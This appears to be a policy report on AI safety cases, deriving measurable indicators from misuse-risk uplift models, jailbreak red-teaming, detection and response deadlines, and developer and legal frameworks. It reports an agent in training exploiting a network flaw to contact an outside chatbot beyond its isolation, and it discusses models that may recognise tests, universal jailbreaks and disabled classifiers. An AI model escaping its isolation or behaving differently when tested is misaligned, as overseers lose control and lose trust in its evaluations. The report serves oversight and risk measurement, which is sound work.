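- account bans, with reports to the police in the worst cases;
- rewards for people who report a jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards;
- updates every 24 hours to close the jailbreaks that the developer has found.

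The safety case has to estimate how much protection these barriers give together.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. Each red-team member tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). This gives each member a curve relating time spent to requests fulfilled. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curves.

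These curves show how much time the safeguards cost a misuser. To convert time into risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which starts from five quantities:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year, where an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks on the project;
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time that people invest in an attempt;
- *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*;
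- *D*, the expected damage from one success;
- *E*(*r*), the extra time that the safeguards add to fulfilling *r* requests.

For any version of the assistant, the risk per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the chance of success averaged over the time people invest. Experts estimate one success curve without the assistant and another with the unprotected assistant. The safeguards shift the second curve to the right, because a misuser needs *E*(*r*) more time to reach the same chance of success. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

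Suppose, using invented figures, that there are ten attempts a year, each success causes $1 billion of damage, and the safeguards double the time it takes to get any given amount of help. Someone who spends 12 months then gets as much help as a user of the unprotected assistant would get in six.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with the unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
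|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | 0.41% | 2.8% | 0.82% |
| Expected damage per year | | $41 million | $280 million | $82 million |

The uplift is $41 million a year with safeguards and $239 million without them. If the threshold is $100 million, the developer can offer the assistant only with its safeguards.

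### Corrections to the printed model

Clymer and colleagues' equation for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, since their text defines a separate no-assistant curve and describes the risk with no assistant as the existing level of risk. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also define uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

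In the example, a developer who copied the printed equation would calculate a no-assistant risk of $280 million and an uplift of minus $198 million, as if the assistant prevented harm. The uplift would be negative even if the safeguards delayed a misuser by only one minute, which is dangerous because the top claim could never fail.

If the safeguards quadrupled the time instead of doubling it, the model would give a 12-month attempt a 1% chance of success, which is below the 2% chance with no assistance. A real misuser would stop using the assistant. The developer should therefore use whichever success curve is higher at each point, so that the model doesn't treat the assistant as lowering a misuser's chance of success.

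The developer should also avoid reducing the red team's results to an average delay, because the fastest red-team members matter more to the risk than the typical ones. Suppose half of misusers lose no time to the safeguards and the other half get no help in 12 months. The average loss is six months, as in the table, but the chance of success after 12 months is 6% (the average of 10% and 2%) instead of 4%.

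### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They concede that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative:

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt takes.
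5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and only lose time.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The second and fourth assumptions are the most doubtful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that AI raises the estimated risk in seven. The increase comes from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and none of the four dominates. Clymer and colleagues let only the chance of success vary. In the invented example, if the assistant's existence encouraged people to make 15 attempts a year instead of 10, the uplift would double to $82 million. With 18 attempts it would exceed the threshold, even with equally strong safeguards.

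The evidence on the first assumption is limited. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had no confident view on whether a non-expert could gain meaningfully from a single session. It expected sustained help over months to matter more.

Expected damage is the sum of the expected damage from each attempt, whether or not the attempts are independent, so independence matters less than it seems to. The exception is when one attempt changes another's chance of success, for example when a misuser publishes a jailbreak that others can copy.

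The fifth assumption is conservative in one respect, since the red team may choose the easiest requests first while a real misuser needs particular answers. But it also assumes that the misuser uses only one assistant. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices given access to several companies' models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based biology problems as novices who had only the internet. Someone who divides a project among several assistants may look harmless in each developer's logs.

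In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that has both legitimate and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. These are self-reports about models from 2025, and the safeguards may not have been meant to block some of the information. But if a developer got a similar result in its own trial of its current safeguards, the time they add in its uplift model would be close to zero. The uplift in the example would then be near $239 million instead of $41 million.

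### Three months to the threshold, one month to respond

Safeguards can fail suddenly if someone finds a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request and could give every novice something close to the unprotected assistant. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by starting attempts at random times and removing the protection at a chosen moment. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had to do the rest of the work. They conclude that responding within one month is fast enough.

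The simulation's pseudo-code counts some progress twice. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of success when the safeguards fail, and the unprotected assistant would raise this to 2% over the next month. The pseudo-code adds the two and returns 3% instead of 2%. If the published graph uses the same calculation, the error is on the safe side, because the corrected risk would take longer than three months to reach the threshold.

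The month in the safety case runs from the moment the developer identifies the risk. Detection therefore has to fit into the two spare months, along with any overrun and any error in the three-month estimate. One way to divide the 90 days is:

| Stage | Planned | From the spare 60 days | Limit | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, from the first use of a weakness until the developer confirms it | | 30 days | 30 days | Age of each weakness at confirmation, which the developer finds by searching old traffic for it |
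| Decision, until a named person orders a response | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days | Time from confirmation to the order |
| Repair, until the red team can no longer use the weakness | 25 days | 10 days | 35 days | Time from the order to a successful retest |
| Reserve | | 15 days | 15 days | Forecast time for the risk to reach the threshold |

If decision and repair together take more than 30 days, the claim of a one-month response is false, but the top claim can still hold until the limits run out. A developer that hasn't repaired the weakness by day 75 should restrict access to the assistant, a step that takes effect immediately.

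Detection gets half of the spare time because it can easily be the longest stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks.

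Developers can measure decision and repair times in drills before release, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. The AI Security Institute suggests that an incident team facing a publicly posted jailbreak could consult the safety case to judge whether the remaining safeguards are enough. A drill would show whether the team can find that answer in the safety case within five days. Average repair time should include open cases at their current age, because an average over finished repairs leaves out the slowest ones.

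The developer can't calculate a detection time for a weakness that it never finds. It can instead have an independent team exploit weaknesses in the live system, using harmless stand-in requests, and record how long the monitoring staff take to notice. If the staff notice 20 out of 20 test exploits within 30 days, the developer can be 95% confident that they would notice at least 86% of similar exploits in that time.

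The three-month forecast can also change. In the invented example, suppose that after a complete failure the uplift rises linearly from $41 million to $239 million over ten months, crossing $100 million after three. If weaker safeguards had already let the uplift drift up to $80 million, it would cross after about 38 days, leaving eight days for detection. The developer should therefore recalculate the forecast after every evaluation, and shorten the limits or restrict access when the forecast falls below 90 days.

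### From claims to metrics

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the risk estimate as a continuous signal during deployment, but the estimate can't be an indicator by Koopman's definition because much of it is expert judgement. It can change when an expert revises their view of the damage from a successful misuse attempt, even if nobody has measured anything new. The measured inputs and testable claims are better places to attach indicators.

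The indicators in the table below were newly derived for this report from the claims and assumptions of Clymer and colleagues, and the thresholds are illustrative.

| Claim or assumption | Metric | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only novices on the known pathway matter | Confirmed serious misuse by skilled people or along another pathway | One case | Abuse investigations, police |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Share of confirmed harmful requests that match nothing in the evaluation set | 10% of the latest 50 | Investigations, outside reports |
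| The tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use | Share of traffic that goes through an unevaluated safeguard version or access route | Anything above zero | Deployment records, checked against all requests answered |
| The red team is more capable than novices | Share of new weaknesses that outsiders found first | One in four over a year | Bounty reports, government testers, public posts |
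| A ban costs a misuser as much time as the model adds | Median time for a banned user to return | Less than the added time | Test accounts, linked accounts |
| Jailbreaks are beyond a novice's means | Lowest price of a working universal jailbreak | $30,000, a novice's whole budget | Black-market monitoring |
| Ten attempts happen each year | Confirmed attempts in 12 months | Nine, if the developer expects to confirm half | Investigations, police |
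| Success takes at least two weeks | Shortest time in which a novice completes stand-in tasks with the assistant | Three weeks | Repeated trials |
| The developer corrects risks within a month | Time from confirming a weakness to a successful retest | 30 days | Incident records |
| The safeguards stay in place | Time during which the assistant answered requests that no classifier had checked | One hour a month | Count of requests answered against count checked |

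The first row matters because the argument doesn't cover skilled misusers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and financially motivated criminals. Someone has to check each such case against the threshold, because a case refutes the claim only if it could cause harm on that scale. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds a less obvious group, experts in neighbouring fields who use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

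The row on unevaluated versions covers access routes as well as software because a safeguard can perform differently depending on what surrounds it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested how well biology assistants told harmful requests from harmless ones and broke the result down by component. The model provider's blocking accounted for 55.3 points of the measured difference, and two downstream controllers accounted for −4.3 and 0.0. A company that credited its own controller with the result could switch to another provider and lose nearly all its protection. The study concludes that evaluators should test the whole route by which a user reaches the model.

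The threshold for the number of attempts has to allow for attempts that the developer never confirms. If there are ten attempts a year and the developer confirms half of them, it will confirm five on average, and nine or more about 7% of the time. If there are 20, it has a 67% chance of confirming at least nine. The assumption that it confirms half is the weak point, since a developer that confirms only a tenth would confirm about two of the 20.

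The one-hour limit on unchecked traffic depends on the sixth assumption. An hour is harmless if novices can use only a few answers a day, but someone who has prepared a long list of questions could collect months' worth of answers in that hour. The developer needs a stricter limit if its trials show that stored answers are nearly as useful as continuing help.

### Attempts that nobody sees

Most of these metrics count misuse that the developer has detected, so a falling count can mean that the safeguards are working or that they are missing more misuse. Suppose 100 people a month make harmful requests and the classifiers flag 80 of them. Then a new jailbreak spreads and the classifiers flag only 30 of the 100. Flags fall by more than 60%, which looks like progress, while the number of people who get through rises from 20 to 70.

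Flags can disappear altogether. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off logging as well as blocking, so this traffic produced no flags.

This also bears on the claim that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues support that claim partly on the grounds that nobody outside the company seems likely to be willing and able to remove them. In Anthropic's case, the company's own setting removed them. Comparing requests answered with requests checked, as in the last row of the table, would have exposed the gap at once, provided that the comparison covered every route to the model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap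 was open, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Some of the other metrics have a narrower version of the same problem. Investigators mostly confirm requests that the classifiers caught, and developers train classifiers on requests like those in the evaluation set. The share of confirmed requests that fall outside the set will therefore look low even if misusers are asking for something quite different. The return time of banned users leaves out anyone who comes back unrecognised, and these users are probably the fastest to return. The developer can correct for this by repeating the original ban evaluation every few months, with testers trying to regain access.

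A developer can cross-check a misuse classifier by independently sampling conversations. A purely random sample rarely works because serious misuse is so rare. If one conversation in a million is part of an attempt, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including at least one. If the developer first narrows the traffic to the relevant field of science, and one conversation in 1,000 there is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The developer should narrow the traffic with a tool other than the classifier under test, or the sample will leave out the same conversations the classifier misses.

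When Anthropic found its gap, it had a newer model read every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 62 remained after the company excluded those from its own teams and from red-teaming. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is much better evidence than a count of zero flags. It would be stronger if staff had also read a sample of the transcripts the model judged harmless, to estimate how many cases of misuse it missed.

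Bounty reports come from people with a reason to find weaknesses, but their number depends on how many people are looking and what the bounty pays. The developer should track reports per active participant. It can also compare the bounty hunters' findings with the red team's to estimate how many weaknesses remain unknown. Suppose the red team finds 12 weaknesses and the bounty hunters find ten, six of them the same. If the two searches are independent, there are about 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 weaknesses in total, of which the two groups have found 16. With an overlap of two, they would have found 20 of an estimated 60. Both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses, which inflates the overlap, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

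Outside testers help for the same reason. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute appeared much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. A month with few bounty reports is therefore weak evidence that few weaknesses exist.

Reports from customers, police forces, vendors and other developers are the only channel that doesn't depend on what the developer can see in its own traffic. They arrive late and rarely, so they are mainly useful for checking whether the other indicators gave any warning.

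### Where the model is weakest

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is usually better than none. Experiments have not yet narrowed the uncertainty much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reviews several biology trials that found small or statistically insignificant effects, including the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on written and computer tasks. A success curve based on Zhang and colleagues' result could be several times higher than one based on the trials that found little effect.

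In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) extend the approach and remove two of the doubtful assumptions. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. Any of the three factors can change in their general formula, but their main calculation holds the harm per success fixed. They also multiply the harm with AI by an exposure factor for the form of release. This factor is 1 for open access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for published weights.

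A developer whose last resort is to restrict access can use the exposure factor to work out how far the restriction would have to cut misuse. In the invented example, suppose a universal jailbreak has raised the total risk to $280 million, of which $41 million would exist anyway. To bring the uplift below $100 million, the total has to fall below $141 million, so the exposure factor has to be about 0.5 or less. But Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on this point, the effect of release conditions. They treat their values as illustrations and call for audited measurements of how safeguards perform. For biological risk, they found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

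The safety case is also hard to make for some kinds of harm. Test requests can't cover every route to a harm that has many, and Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the routes that are easiest or closest to harmless use. If a few requests are enough to cause harm, misusers can finish before anyone responds, so a time-to-repair indicator is nearly useless and the argument has to rest on how many requests get through. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open question.

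Being cautious about every uncertain number creates the opposite problem, which Clymer and colleagues call "crying wolf". If a developer doubles each of five quantities that are multiplied together, the estimate will be 32 times too high. An assistant that poses a tenth of the tolerable risk would then appear to pose about three times the tolerable risk, and staff would soon stop taking the estimate seriously. It is better to calculate both a best estimate and a cautious one, use the cautious one to decide on release, and set the field alarms on changes in the measured inputs.

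False alarms also affect users. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* set a limit of 20% on how often its systems could obstruct harmless requests, but the upper estimates for the two systems it retested were 51.8% and 40.9%. Safeguards that obstruct so much legitimate work create pressure inside the company to loosen them or grant exemptions. The rate at which they obstruct harmless requests can therefore serve as a leading indicator for the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, as well as a measure of customer satisfaction.

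## What AI developers and regulators specify so far

Developers of language models publish many safety targets, but few would work as indicators. To check a claim about a model in use, a target needs a metric, a threshold, a link to that claim and data from use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced models as nascent, so some gaps in these targets are unsurprising.

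### OpenAI's limits on response time

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's path from training to public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

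The most precise figure is in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which promises that a system able to stop any research job will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

OpenAI had already set two other limits in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the job.

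An incident on 20 September can be measured against these limits. An agent in training found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

| Stage | OpenAI's limit | 20 September, as 日本時事新聞 reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue an alert | 30 minutes after the monitors pick up the activity | Monitors detected it within 15 minutes |
| Pause the job | 30 minutes, unless staff can dismiss the alert | Review began after 3 minutes; the job stopped after 2.5 hours |
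| End the model's output | 35 seconds after the decision | Not reported |

If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allows. The slow part was deciding to stop. Halting the output faster would have made little difference, since 35 seconds is 0.4% of 2.5 hours.

The 35-second limit can support a narrow claim that the halting system works, which OpenAI could test in every drill and real halt. A claim about harm needs another figure, the longest time an escaped agent can run before the risk becomes unacceptable. If that were one hour, the claim would be that staff stop every escaped agent within an hour of its first unauthorised action, and the metric would be the longest time in the logs between that action and the halt. The September incident would have falsified this claim.

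OpenAI may eventually publish claims of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. This figure is a key performance indicator and does not belong in a safety case, because it measures computing use and no safety claim depends on it.

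### Capability thresholds written in words

OpenAI describes dangerous capabilities mostly in prose. According to its *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. How many systems count as "many" and how often the model must succeed are matters of judgement.

The consequences of reaching a threshold are also a matter of judgement. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level, the lower of two, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical summary by ailabwatch, notes that OpenAI leaves out the details of its capability tests. A model reaches one of the High thresholds if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research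 engineer would. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether a model has done so.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets out claims that a developer should be able to defend once its models pass each capability threshold. For example, if a model could help people with basic training to make known biological weapons, the developer should argue that neither access to its products nor theft of the model makes catastrophic harm by small teams significantly more likely. That could be the top claim of a safety case, but it includes no number. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

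The exception is the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example is a year in which developers use three times as much computing and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

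The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A 36-fold gain in a year is double the baseline rate if the baseline is sixfold, but only 1.6 times that rate if it is ninefold. Anthropic limits this choice by requiring the new rate to be double the fastest it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

The threshold is also met if Anthropic only expects this acceleration. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. On 10 November, the company announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A system card dated 9 November had concluded that its newest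 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card assessed a single model and the prospectus assessed the direction of the company's research.

Acting on a forecast is sensible when safeguards take a long time to build, but outsiders can't check a forecast as they could check a measured indicator. Anthropic could publish both, for instance with an alarm when measured progress reaches 1.5 times the baseline and a limit at twice the baseline.

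### Anthropic's numbered claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to the structure of a safety case. The part on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models.

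The same part lists limitations, which can be read as defeaters. One is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would undercut the claim based on its alignment assessment. A developer could derive an indicator from this defeater by comparing the rate of rule-breaking in tests with the rate its monitors find in ordinary internal work, and setting a limit on the difference.

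Anthropic has also published a comparison that resembles an indicator for its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later.

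This has a metric, a threshold and a natural claim, which is that the company's own testers are better than the people trying to get past its safeguards. The claim can become false again if outsiders learn a new technique, so the comparison makes more sense as a permanent indicator, repeated every few months, than as a goal to meet once.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds in its early warning evaluations so that a model triggers the alert before it reaches a critical level. An alert threshold therefore works like the alarm value in an argument margin, and the claim behind it is that the model hasn't reached the critical level.

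The framework describes the critical levels in words and contains no scores for the alerts. For misuse, the company writes a safety case before general release and can revise it afterwards. The early warnings come from tests, so they are evidence about an inability claim, not about whether safeguards work after release.

### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic approach, borrowed from risk management in other industries. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a test. A key control indicator measures how strong the safeguards are. The developer sets thresholds for both together, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the total risk stays tolerable as long as the control indicator meets its own.

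Suppose the risk threshold is a score of 60% on proxy tasks, and the control threshold is that a red team needs at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak (both figures are invented).

| Proxy score | Hours to find a jailbreak | Claim that the model lacks the capability | Claim that safeguards prevent misuse | Is the risk tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 150 | Holds | Holds | Yes |
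| 40% | 20 | Holds | False | Yes, while the score stays low |
| 70% | 150 | False | Holds | Yes, if 100 hours is enough |
| 70% | 20 | False | False | No |

Under UL 4600, each of these metrics would be a separate indicator with its own claim. Pairing them also shows how the claims combine. The top claim fails only when both of these claims fail, so a developer need not treat weak safeguards on a harmless model as an emergency.

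The pair isn't automatically tied to a claim, however. Its thresholds come from a limit on total risk, and somebody still has to write down why 100 hours of protection is enough for a model that scores 60%. That reasoning is a step in the argument and can have defeaters. For example, a misuser might buy a jailbreak for much less than 100 hours of work would cost. The pair also doesn't show whether 100 hours is enough for a model that scores 90%, so the developer needs a second pair before the score gets that high.

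Both metrics in the example come from tests. A developer could measure the control indicator in the field by recording how long each new version of the safeguards lasts before an outsider reports a jailbreak, though a long wait might only mean that few people were trying to find one.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

Companies now write separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic likewise addresses legal definitions, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. A model could therefore cross a threshold in a company's own framework without crossing the corresponding threshold in its compliance document, or the reverse.

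The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and developers that sign it agree to monitor these models after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties and public forums.

The part of the code most useful for a safety case covers the report that developers write about each model. In it, they have to justify why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions comes true, they have to update the report. This is very close to deriving indicators from defeaters, but the code does not require a metric and a threshold for each condition. A developer could write "if safeguards become much less effective"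 without deciding how to measure it.

The duties to report incidents are more precise:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
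| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

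An incident report contains data from use, but it isn't an indicator because it isn't tied to a particular claim. A count of reports could become an indicator, but it would need a measure of exposure, a threshold and a claim about how often such incidents should happen.

Legal definitions also leave out many events that matter to a safety case, so a company that investigated only what the law makes it report would miss most of the early warnings. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. The September incident in which an agent questioned an outside chatbot showed that OpenAI's isolation had failed, but it hurt nobody and probably wouldn't qualify unless the agent's behaviour counted as deception of that kind.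 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI investigates every failed safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and that any employee can propose an incident for publication.

### What is missing

| Published item | Measured metric | Threshold | Linked claim | Data from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's time to halt output | Yes | 35 seconds | Only about the halting system | Available from research jobs |
| OpenAI's time to dismiss an alert | Yes | 30 minutes | Implied | Available from research jobs |
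| Anthropic's pace of AI progress | Partly, since a forecast can count | Twice the baseline | Yes | Internal research |
| Anthropic's red team against bounty hunters | Yes | At least as good | Implied | Bounty results |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | Test scores | No figure in the framework | Yes | Tests |
| EU code's conditions for updating a report | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Yes | Yes |
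| Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Events | One event | No | Yes |

The link between metrics and safety claims is the weakest part of current specifications. Developers publish exact limits for things they control, such as how fast a job stops, but state their most important claims in words, without numbers. They could often strengthen the link with little effort, because they already have the metric and only need to write down which claim it bears on. Thresholds for broad claims are harder to set, since nobody has a well-tested model that connects a jailbreak or a benchmark score to expected harm.

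Some secrecy about thresholds is justified. If a developer announces that it bans an account after five flagged requests, a misuser can stop at four and open another account. Publishing the time allowed for a response helps misusers much less, and OpenAI has published its response times. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

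Companies also hesitate to make binding commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a much weaker reason to avoid publishing a threshold than to avoid promising a pause, because a company can report a violation and explain why it is continuing.

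The critics' main objection is that a company can move a flexible threshold to suit its next model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and writes that the change from the previous version broke promises many people had relied on. His complaint shows that a company can abandon a published commitment, but outsiders can notice when it does, which they couldn't if the threshold were private.

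A developer can partly answer both concerns by publishing the claims, the names of the metrics and any violations, and showing the thresholds only to an outside reviewer. The reviewer then needs to see the readings as well as the company's account of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, is based only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.
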